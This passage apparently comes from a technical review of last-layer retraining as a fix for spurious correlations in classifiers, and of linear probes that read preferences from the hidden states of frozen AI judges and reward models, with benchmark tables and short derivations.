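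The examples in step 2 must also be new to the network. When the team drew the balanced set from the original training data, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose only from 55.6% to 58.0%. Memorisation probably explains this, since a network represents the few exceptional examples it has fitted more favourably than new ones. A further experiment supports this explanation. The team trained networks on data without the minority groups, which cut worst-group accuracy to 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. Fitting new last layers to balanced training data, in which the minority examples were now new to the network, raised it to 89.0% and 66.5%. These results suggest refitting a reward model's head on pairs that the model did not train on.

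### Evidence that the network holds the core feature

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests why the method works on Waterbirds. They trained a classifier only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A classifier trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first classifier had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions. The team also found that the scores for a full image were roughly the sum of those for the bird alone and the background alone. This suits a linear head, which only has to change how much each part counts.

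The team then built a harder test out of images that resemble dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. In the most extreme version, the top digit matched the label in every training image. The networks' predictions then depended entirely on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

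A network that scored zero could still encode the bottom half in its final features. The researchers tested this by freezing the network, fitting a logistic regression to those features on balanced images, and measuring accuracy on fresh ones. This decoded accuracy was 99% for 7 against 9 and also high for coats and dresses. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images instead of all of them, all three core features were almost as easy to decode as the task allowed.

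A control experiment makes the result for perfect shortcuts less impressive. The team trained networks on the digit half alone, so that they had never processed a coat or a truck, and then fitted new last layers on the full images. Accuracy was 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Of the networks trained with a perfect shortcut, only the one for 7 against 9 clearly beat this baseline. The network for coats and dresses may therefore have learned nothing about clothes, and its new head may have relied on general-purpose shape detectors. The source of the features doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a working classifier, but general-purpose features are likely to become inadequate as the core feature gets harder, as they did for cars and trucks.

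An experiment with coloured digits, in which each of five classes had its own colour, shows the decline in finer steps. When the colour matched the class in 95% of training images, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. At 99.5%, accuracy rose from 0% to 80.4%, and with a perfect match it rose from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the shortcut scored 94.5%. With a perfect match, the new layer therefore fell about 17 points short of that network, and the 77 points it recovered had been lost to readout error.

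### Whether robust training learns better features

Group DRO trains millions of weights across every layer, but most of its gain comes from a better weighting of features in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared it with ordinary training before and after fitting new last layers to balanced data. On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. If Group DRO had learned better features, it would have kept some of its lead. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points.

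Rosenfeld and colleagues reached a similar view by studying unfamiliar kinds of image. Several robust training methods that had given disappointing results on whole networks did much better when used to train only a linear layer on frozen features, where they often beat ordinary training. The team also proposed rescaling the features of each kind of image to a common mean and spread before fitting the head. This method needs no labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind, and it matched or beat earlier methods.

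Architecture and pretraining mattered far more than robust training. Izmailov and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer rose roughly linearly with the network's performance on its ordinary task. By training a stronger pretrained network in the ordinary way and then retraining its last layer, they reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. They also set a record of 50% for the worst region on the satellite images, where the classes are 62 types of land use and the shortcut is the region of the world.

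Pretraining cannot do all the work, however. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three starting points for the frozen features:

| Source of the frozen features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining, then training on the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| General pretraining only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Training on the task only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, in per cent, after retraining the last layer. Waterbirds has too few images to teach a network what birds look like, so pretraining is essential there. CelebA has enough images to teach a network without pretraining, but classifying hair colour benefits from training on the task. Reward models usually have both pretraining and task training, while prompted AI judges, which have not been tuned for judging, are closer to the middle row.

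### Where a new last layer falls short

When digits perfectly predicted the labels in training, no new last layer could tell cars from trucks much better than one fitted to a network trained only on digits. The network could predict every training label without learning about vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than digits. Making the shortcut imperfect or reducing this gap in difficulty was enough to make the core feature decodable.

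Texture is a more realistic example of a shortcut. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. A classifier's shape bias is the share of images it labels by shape when each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ImageNet network had a shape bias of 21.4%. Training the whole network on stylised images, which keep the shapes but scramble the textures, raised it to 81.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues froze the ordinary network and fitted a new last layer to the same stylised images, shape bias rose to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network. Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

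Both networks were trained on the same stylised images, so most of the difference must come from the layers below the last. The last layer still has some influence, because a classifier can have good shape features and base most of its answers on texture. A network trained fully on a mixture of normal and stylised images had a shape bias of only 34.7%. Another, trained on the mixture and then fine-tuned on normal images, had a shape bias of 20.5%, although its features transferred better to a task that depends on shape.

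In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group, and fitted the new last layer to a small balanced set.

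| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. The average across these two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Much of the change in them looks like a shift in the threshold between benign and malignant, which is a natural result of moving from mostly benign training data to data with equal numbers of each.

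The results for the groups with patches are also odd. A classifier that took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but after ordinary training it scored about 65% on both. After the repair, accuracy was above 95% on both groups with patches and below 86% on both groups without. The pasted patches may have looked different from the real ones, and the new head may have learned to tell them apart, which would replace the old shortcut with a new one. Anyone who builds balanced data by editing examples runs this risk, including those who use a language model to rewrite responses for a reward model.

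Le and colleagues also looked at single neurons. On the skin images, the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of them, including ones that responded only to patches. It kept some that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A linear head can separate the lesion from the patch in these mixed neurons only if other neurons cancel the response to the patch. The evidence for mixed neurons is a handful of heat maps, which the researchers acknowledge are a rough tool.

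### How training can leave the core feature barely learned

Theorists have studied small networks to find out when ordinary training learns the core feature at all. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a network with two layers. Each input contains the core feature at strength β_c, the shortcut at strength β_s, and some noise, and the shortcut matches the label in a fraction α of the training examples. Let x be how strongly a neuron responds to one of the two features. Each training step changes it by roughly

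x → x + ηAx²

where η is the learning rate. The growth factor A is at most β_c³ for the core feature and at least β_s³(2α − 1) for the shortcut, apart from constants. Because growth depends on the square of x, whichever feature gets ahead pulls away quickly.

The network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature when β_s³(2α − 1) is larger than β_c³. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. If it is twice as strong and the neuron starts with equal responses to both, the neuron's response to the core feature has grown by only about 16% by the time its response to the shortcut starts to grow rapidly. According to the theorem, after a certain number of steps the network has learned the shortcut but "almost does not learn the core feature", and its worst-group accuracy is zero. A new last layer fitted at that point would have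 little information about the core feature to use.

The theorem covers only the early part of training, and networks normally train for longer. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) followed the later part in tasks built from strings of bits, where the label was a complicated function of some bits and the shortcut was a simpler function of others. The shortcut slowed learning, but given unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the complicated function perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

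The size of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the shortcut is right with probability λ and the network has learned to trust it to exactly that degree. On the share λ of examples where the shortcut works, the network's remaining error is 1 − λ. On the share 1 − λ where it fails, the remaining error is λ. The average remaining error, which drives further learning, is therefore 2λ(1 − λ). Without a shortcut it would be ½. So the core feature is learned at

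4λ(1 − λ)

times its normal speed at first, which is 36% for λ = 0.9 and 4% for λ = 0.99. For a perfect shortcut the factor is zero, which fits the failure on cars and trucks.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible result for another two-layer network in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Ordinary training strengthened both features throughout, but it strengthened the shortcut faster when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label. The researchers also proved that a robust training objective applied afterwards could not learn new features, so features that ordinary training had learned poorly stayed that way. Retraining only the last layer is even more limited, because it cannot change the features at all. In the paper's experiments, longer ordinary training before the repair improved the final results. In both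 the two-layer theorems and the experiments on real images, the core feature is most at risk of being learned poorly when the shortcut is nearly perfect, when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature, or when training stops early.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the core function and the shortcut in the bit-string tasks, and that few neurons carried a large weight for both in image tasks. Retraining the last layer worked by lowering the weights on the shortcut's neurons. The shortcut remained in the representation after the network had learned the core feature, so a head later fitted to biased data could use it again. The separation between neurons is more encouraging than the mixed neurons in the skin-lesion network, but the bit-string tasks kept the two features on different bits by design, and the researchers note that real data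 may not separate them so cleanly.

Ordinary training leaves the core feature unchanged or slowly strengthens it, whereas the training of Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders made a feature undetectable by linear probes.

### Why the method works

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), but their first explanation was wrong.

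Neural collapse may explain why retraining the last layer on held-out data helps. In neural collapse, long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards a single point, the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so the original last layer would fit them and neglect the smaller ones. Features of held-out examples do not collapse. A new last layer fitted to them might therefore learn the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which theory links to good worst-group accuracy in some settings.

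The researchers checked each link. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes, which would approach zero under neural collapse. This ratio stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training, and was similar on training and held-out data. The new last layers were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations from about −0.14 to 0.53.

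They then trained networks on data in which the minority groups were between 5% and 100% of the size of the majority groups, and fitted new last layers to held-out data with the same range of ratios, keeping the amount of data constant. The new layer clearly improved results only when its data were better balanced than the network's, and it made results worse when its data were less balanced. A network with a new last layer fitted at a given ratio scored much like a network trained in full at that ratio. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA, and about 0.80 on MultiNLI.

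When the benchmarks kept their natural imbalance and neither stage corrected for it, retraining the last layer was either no better than ordinary training, within the margin of error, or worse. The earlier gains had other causes. On Waterbirds, the held-out data had come from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with a poor class-balancing method, which left more for the new layer to correct.

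Hill and colleagues explain two popular variants in the same way. One balances the classes but not the groups, which requires no shortcut labels but still changes the group proportions somewhat. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA and blond men 1%, so giving blond and non-blond people equal shares raises blond men to about 3.3%. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and the variant doesn't help there.

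The other variant, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β_y · exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original classifier gave to the correct class, β_y corrects for the size of the class, and γ is a setting to tune. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Since a classifier that relies on a shortcut is most often wrong where the shortcut fails, these weights favour the minority groups without anyone labelling them. With γ = 0 the method reduces to class balancing.

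So the new data must include enough examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On this evidence, refitting a reward model's head on a random sample of new preference data would leave its length bias roughly unchanged. Making the groups equal in size is a good rule of thumb, but not necessarily optimal. On MultiNLI, the best mixture contains more examples from the majority groups, and worst-group accuracy fell slightly as the groups approached equal size.

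The method of balancing matters too. One can discard examples from the large groups or give more weight to those in the small ones. Stromberg and colleagues worked out the right weight for two classes of unequal size. If π is the share of the smaller class and δ is again the ratio of features to examples, the weight that equalises the two error rates under their model is

(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

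The usual choice is the first term alone, which is 4 when π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, whereas the full formula gives 7. In the model, with the class centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, a weight of 7 gives an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 9.1% after discarding examples until the classes are equal in size. If δ is greater than 2π, no finite weight balances the errors.

Discarding examples has often worked better in practice than weighting them. Kirichenko and colleagues describe it as essential to their method. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues found it consistently better than the usual weights when they fitted last layers to group-balanced data. These results do not necessarily conflict with the theory. On Waterbirds, with about 500 examples and 2,048 features, δ is around 4, far outside the range of the formula, and Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier results that weights have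 little or no effect on such flexible models.

Hill and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training learns the core feature, or how balanced data lead the new layer to reweight it. In bit-string tasks, the new layer gives less weight to a separate group of neurons, but this may not happen in large networks.

### How evaluators differ from these classifiers

Some later methods for updating reward heads use this approach, but the benchmarks used to test it are easier than preference data. Most have one known shortcut, and every example is labelled for it. An evaluator may favour length, lists, confidence, flattery and jargon all at once, and preference datasets rarely record any of these except length.

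Balancing the data on one shortcut does not protect against another. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, tested this on domino images whose bottom half had two shortcuts, its style (a digit or an item of clothing) and its colour. When colour was also strongly correlated with the label, a new last layer fitted to data balanced on style alone had far lower worst-group accuracy than one fitted to data balanced on both. The gap widened as the colour correlation grew.

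Their own method uses no shortcut labels. Within each class, it takes equal numbers of the examples with the highest and lowest loss, assuming that the high-loss examples are mostly those where some shortcut fails. This did better than balancing on style, presumably because the losses reflect every shortcut the classifier uses. On UrbanCars, another image dataset with a shortcut that the labels leave out, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 18.7% to 82.1%. Deep Feature Reweighting reached 79.6%, a difference within the spread between runs.

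This may work less well for evaluators. Ghaznavi and colleagues left the two text datasets out of the fully label-free test because their procedure for choosing settings could not separate the groups in them. Qiu and colleagues found that methods that infer the minority groups from an early model's mistakes fail when the shortcut is nearly as complex as the core feature, since the network then learns both together. Also, where annotators of preference data agree only about two thirds of the time, many of the highest-loss pairs will have the wrong label, and a head fitted to them would learn the annotators' mistakes.

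Labelling the shortcuts by hand is possible but soon becomes laborious. For a reward model, a group is a set of pairs in which the better response has more, or less, of some feature. Five such features give 32 combinations. With 60 pairs in each, the size of the balanced groups in the skin-lesion study, that makes 1,920 pairs. That isn't many, but some combinations will be very rare, such as pairs in which the better answer is short, plain, hesitant and blunt. Writing such answers to order brings back the risk of pasted patches.

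Preference labels are also less reliable than the labels in Waterbirds, where each bird is labeled correctly regardless of its background, so the mismatched images clearly show the classifier's error. Annotators who like confident answers will mislabel some of the pairs in which the more confident answer is worse, and those pairs are needed to correct the shortcut. Length is also partly related to quality, so fitting a head to data in which the two are unrelated would discard useful information. The resulting loss could exceed the few points of mean accuracy that the classifiers lost.

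Preference data are easier in one respect. The benchmark shortcuts that did lasting damage to the features matched the label in nearly every training example, but lists matched it only 65.5% of the time in the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. At that rate, the factor 4λ(1 − λ) is about 0.90, so in the bit-string model the shortcut would slow the learning of the core feature by only about a tenth.

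## Probes on frozen AI judges and reward models

To test whether a frozen evaluator's hidden states contain the information a better head would need, researchers fit a probe that predicts from those states which of two responses people preferred. If the probe agrees with people much more often than the evaluator does, a better head exists, at least for pairs like the ones used for fitting.

### Building a preference probe

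Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the probes in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* from contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. Each prompt contains both answers and a question about which is better, then ends with a verdict, "Choice 1" in one prompt and "Choice 2" in the other. They ran the judge on both prompts and stored the hidden state of the last token in each, h₁ and h₂.

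Most of what these two vectors encode is the same, such as the topic, the wording of the answers and the question, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Two differences remain. The tokens "1" and "2" have different vectors whatever the answers are, and one of the two verdicts fits the model's assessment of the answers better than the other. Centring removes the difference between the tokens. If μ₁ is the average of h₁ over the whole dataset and μ₂ the average of h₂, the input to the probe is

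d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂)

The tokens contribute the same amount to every pair, so subtracting the averages removes their contribution entirely. If the better answer comes first about half the time, centring also removes any constant bias towards Choice 1, because this bias adds the same amount to every difference.

With human labels, the rest is logistic regression:

P(answer 1 is better) = σ(w·d)

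This is the calculation that fits a reward model's head, except that both hidden states come from prompts that contain both answers.

To find a direction without labels, Maiya and colleagues used principal component analysis, which picks the one along which the vectors d vary most. They assumed that once the shared content and the tokens are removed, the pairs differ most in which verdict the model represents as correct. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method sorts the pairs into two groups but doesn't identify the group in which answer 1 is better. A few labels or the judge's own verdicts can identify it.

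Both probes need two passes through the model for each pair, as does asking the judge for a verdict in both orders. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, both beat prompting and reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8 (F1 balances false alarms against misses, and 1 is perfect). The team then tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on six more datasets. Three contained summaries and stories that people had graded for qualities such as coherence, and three tested common sense. The label-free probes beat verdicts averaged over both orders in every case except one, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Within a family, the label-free probe on a small model usually beat prompting of a much larger one. Probes fitted to 5,000 labelled examples did better than the label-free probes.

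On MT-Bench, the labelled probes improved smoothly across layers and levelled off about 40–50% of the way through the network. The label-free probes jumped from an F1 of about 0.5 to about 0.8 at some layer in the first half, and within a model family the jump came earlier in larger models. A labelled probe can work as long as the preference is present in the hidden state, but a label-free probe works only if the preference is the largest difference there.

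### Fifty judges on adversarial pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram gave the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer tends to look better, to 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families. They scored every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. They also fitted two kinds of probe to each frozen judge and tested them on held-out pairs using five-fold cross-validation.

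One kind, the lens probe, applies the judge's own final step to the hidden state at every layer, as if the network ended there. This gives one number per layer, which measures how strongly that layer favours A over B. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe is a logistic regression with 40 weights and a constant. The other kind works on the hidden states themselves. It compresses them to their 48 main components and fits 49 parameters. The compression matters because LLMBar has only 319 adversarial pairs.

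| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3 |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6 |
| Average of the verdict readings at all layers | 46.1 |
| Lens probe | 75.8 |
| Hidden-state probe | 84.6 |

When verdicts were averaged over both answer orders, 72% of the judges scored below chance, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part of the benchmark. Averaging the two orders lowered accuracy because it removed some randomness that position bias had added to a systematic preference for the better-looking answer. Averaging over layers hardly improved accuracy, so the lens probe's gain comes from the weights it learned from the labels.

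On pairs like these, the best linear head has an error rate of at most about 15%, compared with 54% for the averaged verdict. By the definition used here, that is a large amount of readout error, regardless of what the new head relies on. The head could rely on length, since always picking the shorter answer scores 80% on these pairs. It could also learn to reverse the judge's averaged verdicts, which would score 54.4% if applied to every pair.

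Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of each pair, including length, position, formatting and certain words. They used regression to remove the part of each probe's inputs that these features predicted, then fitted the probe to the remainder. The lens probe fell to 61.0% and the hidden-state probe to 68.6%. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels scored 50.0% and 50.7%, and the real probe beat its shuffled counterpart for all 50 judges. In a separate check on a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4%, about 20 points above the averaged verdict's 48.2%. This is the fairest comparison, because both figures come from the same pairs and length helps neither method.

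The lead could still depend on something the nine features don't measure. In many of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the right answer came from a weaker model than the wrong one. A probe might learn to favour the weaker model's writing style, and counting words, lists and bold text would not fully control for that.

### Where the gain disappears

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other benchmarks: RewardBench 2, JudgeBench, the older RewardBench, MT-Bench, votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and two collections of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges, in per cent. The second column shows how well a classifier predicts the human label from the length of the responses alone.

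| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
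| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The lens probe beats the plain verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average. Averaging the verdict over both orders gains 4.8 of those points without any labels. Compared with this averaged verdict, the hidden-state probe gains 39 points on LLMBar, 22 on RewardBench 2 and about 6 on each of the next two rows of the table. On the other four benchmarks, it ranges from about 4 points better to nearly 3 points worse.

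The rows are ordered by the length-only score, which Mukherjee and Sitaram call the surface-confound score. Its rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the plain verdict is 0.90, and a correlation that high would arise by chance about once in 200 times. Dropping any one benchmark leaves the correlation between 0.86 and 0.96. The judges' accuracy predicts the gain poorly. They therefore recommend computing the surface-confound score first, then using a probe if the score is above roughly 0.75 and averaging over the two orders otherwise.

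This correlation can be interpreted in two ways. Mukherjee and Sitaram take it to mean that surface features mislead the judge's output most on benchmarks where those features are closely linked to the labels, so bypassing the output helps there. But the same correlation would appear if the probes had simply learned the link between length and the label, since that rule works best where the length-only score is highest. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both probes. The two interpretations predict different results once length is controlled for, and the evidence from the controls is mixed. On LLMBar, a lead of about 20 points remains. On RewardBench 2, where the nine surface features together predict 98% of the labels, the probe still scores 8.6 points above its shuffled control after those features are removed.

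The most informative failure is on JudgeBench, where length does not help, the probes do no better than the averaged verdict, and every method scores within five points of chance. Other evaluators now score above 80% on JudgeBench, so the labels are not the obstacle. More likely, these judges had not computed which answer was correct by the verdict token, which would make their mistakes representation errors. A few hundred labels might also be too few to detect a weak correctness signal, so the result doesn't rule out a better head.

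Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested probes on rubric grading. They predicted that probes would have no advantage there, because a judge that grades one answer at a time can't be swayed by the answers' order or relative length. They found no advantage across 50 judges on one set of human rubric scores in Indian languages and 44 on another, with 80 scores in each set. But neither the judges' own scores (−0.006 and 0.013) nor the probes' (0.017 and −0.053) had much correlation with the human ones. The result therefore can't show whether the judges' outputs keep all the information their representations hold about the human scores, or whether the representations hold none. Eighty examples are also very few for fitting a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite earlier work by Lai and colleagues, who improved single-answer grading by combining the score readings from several layers of a frozen judge.

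### Whether the judge uses what the probe finds

Probe accuracy is evidence for only one of the three claims introduced earlier, that the preference can be decoded from a hidden state. Showing that the judge used the decoded preference to reach its verdict would require tracing the computation itself, which Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have not done. Their interventions on hidden states do change verdicts, but the depth in the network at which this becomes possible is almost unrelated to how much a judge gains from a probe (correlation 0.06 across 39 judges).

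Maiya and colleagues tested more directly whether the judges relied on the direction their probe had found. They removed it from the hidden state at every layer while the judge produced its verdicts on MT-Bench. The F1 score changed by at most 0.03, which they take as evidence that the judges did not rely on that direction. Several directions may carry the same information, so removing one would leave the others available. They also suggest that a contrast pair may capture something slightly different from judging, because the probe reads the model's response to a verdict already in the text, and forming a verdict may use other features.

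A probe can still work as a new head, but it is misleading to describe it as reading out the judge's suppressed opinion.

### Whether the labels taught the probe

A probe trained on labels gets information that the judge never had, so its accuracy doesn't show that the judge "knew" the better answer all along, as people often say of these experiments. For example, a probe can learn from LLMBar's labels that shorter answers win, even if the hidden states encode nothing about quality.

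*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), a study of probes for grammar, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own ability to learn the task. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them well only by learning the assignment from its training examples. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity can also fit random labels well, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how the representation is organised.

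The shuffled labels in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study are a weaker control. Shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, so even a flexible probe will score about 50% on pairs it has not trained on. A score of 50.7% is good evidence that nothing leaked from the training pairs into the test pairs, but it does not measure how easily the probe learns an arbitrary rule. A control task for preferences would need a rule that is arbitrary but consistent. For example, one could assign each word a random value and label a response "better" if its first word has the higher value. If a probe learned this rule nearly as well as it learned human preferences, its accuracy on the real task would be unimpressive.

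A length-only baseline shows how much can be learned from the labels without a language model, and a small text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much can be learned from wording and tone. If a probe's accuracy came only from its labels, it would not matter which judge supplied the hidden states. Across the eight benchmarks, verdicts averaged 50% accuracy for the weakest quarter of judges and 67% for the strongest. Probes trained on the same labels raised these figures to 65% and about 73%. The labels therefore close roughly half of the gap between weak and strong judges, and the rest depends on the representation.

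Label-free probes are the best evidence that judges represent preferences in a usable form without being taught, since labels could have determined at most the sign of each probe's direction. Maiya and colleagues compared the directions their probes found in Llama 3.1 70B across the six datasets. The label-free directions were mostly similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7 once their signs matched. The directions found with labels were nearly perpendicular to each other, which suggests that each probe had fitted much that was specific to its dataset.

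They also ran an experiment that separates the two explanations well. They fitted probes only on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts, so the probes could not have learned from the labels that the better-looking answer was wrong. Accuracy fell for both the probes and prompting, but with Llama 3.1 70B it fell less for the probes on all but one of the adversarial subsets. A probe can therefore partly resist a surface bias even when its training data contains no examples that correct it. Together with the results on the length-balanced subset, this suggests that the hidden states of judges contain a readable signal of quality, but that the headline figure of 84.6% considerably overstates it.

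An engineer who has labels from the data the evaluator will run on has little practical need to know where the rule came from. The rule's origin becomes important when the data change, because a rule such as "shorter wins" may then favor the worse response.

### Small models and matters of taste

If a judge's hidden states can contain a better judgment than its verdict, the hidden states of a model too small to judge well may still be useful. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that judging text requires much less capacity than writing it. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, grade each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy. They then fitted simple classifiers to the hidden states of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

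A prompted 1.7-billion-parameter model separated grades of 4 and 5 from lower ones with an average F1 of 0.52 over all aspects and benchmarks, and a probe on the same model reached 0.81. Predicting the exact grade was much harder, and most probes scored between 0.4 and 0.65.

Li and colleagues kept equal numbers of each grade, so 60% of the answers count as low quality, and a classifier that always predicts "low" earns an F1 of 0.45. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that they trained on the same labels, also averaged 0.45. It evidently learned nothing, so its score doesn't show how much a text classifier could learn from these labels. The datasets are also tiny; for fluency on one of the mathematics benchmarks, balancing the grades left 85 answers, 17 of them for testing. Li and colleagues picked the best of many combinations of layers, pooling method and classifier. The selected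 layers ranged from the 1st to the 28th without much pattern, as one would expect if noise had influenced some of the choices.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's probe also doesn't seem to have learned a general measure of quality. When Li and colleagues trained it on one mathematics benchmark and tested it on the other, its average F1 was 0.46, about the same as always predicting "low". Since every label came from DeepSeek-V3, the probe can at best reproduce that judge's ratings, including its biases, with less compute. That may be enough for filtering large amounts of similar data, the team's intended use.

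*JudgeBreak* is a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that focuses on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. It covers creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or an unaided GPT-5.4 judge. Choosing the layer by cross-validation added 8 points on average. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes from large margins in some of them.

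The probes' largest margin was on creative writing graded by experts. They agreed with the experts 96% of the time, while reward models agreed only 11–15% of the time, on all 14 dimensions of quality. Agreement that far below 50% means the reward models distinguished good writing from bad quite reliably but scored the bad writing higher. Reversing their scores would have given 85–89% agreement, so most of their error on this task is readout error that a change of sign would remove. Part of the probes' 8-point average advantage comes from labels of the local experts' preferences, which probes need for each setting and which the reward models and the unaided judge did not have. Optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance, and none exceeded 57% on two of the datasets.

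### Probes of reward models

A reward model's single score doesn't show which qualities the model responds to. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward model that scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, wrong one at −0.92. The ranking is right, but it might reflect correctness, brevity or both.

The MRMBench benchmark replaces the head of a frozen reward model with a linear classifier for one attribute at a time. Each of the six attributes has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 human-labelled training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The team also ran the same classifiers on chat models not trained as reward models, a suitable baseline for measuring what reward training adds to the representation. The table shows accuracy on the easier, two-way version of each task. GPM is a reward model built on the chat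 model in the first column.

| Attribute | Llama 3.1 8B chat model | GPM, 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Reward training raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 75.2% to 79.6%, and more than a third of the total improvement was in harmlessness. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations, but most of what the classifiers can read was already in the chat model.

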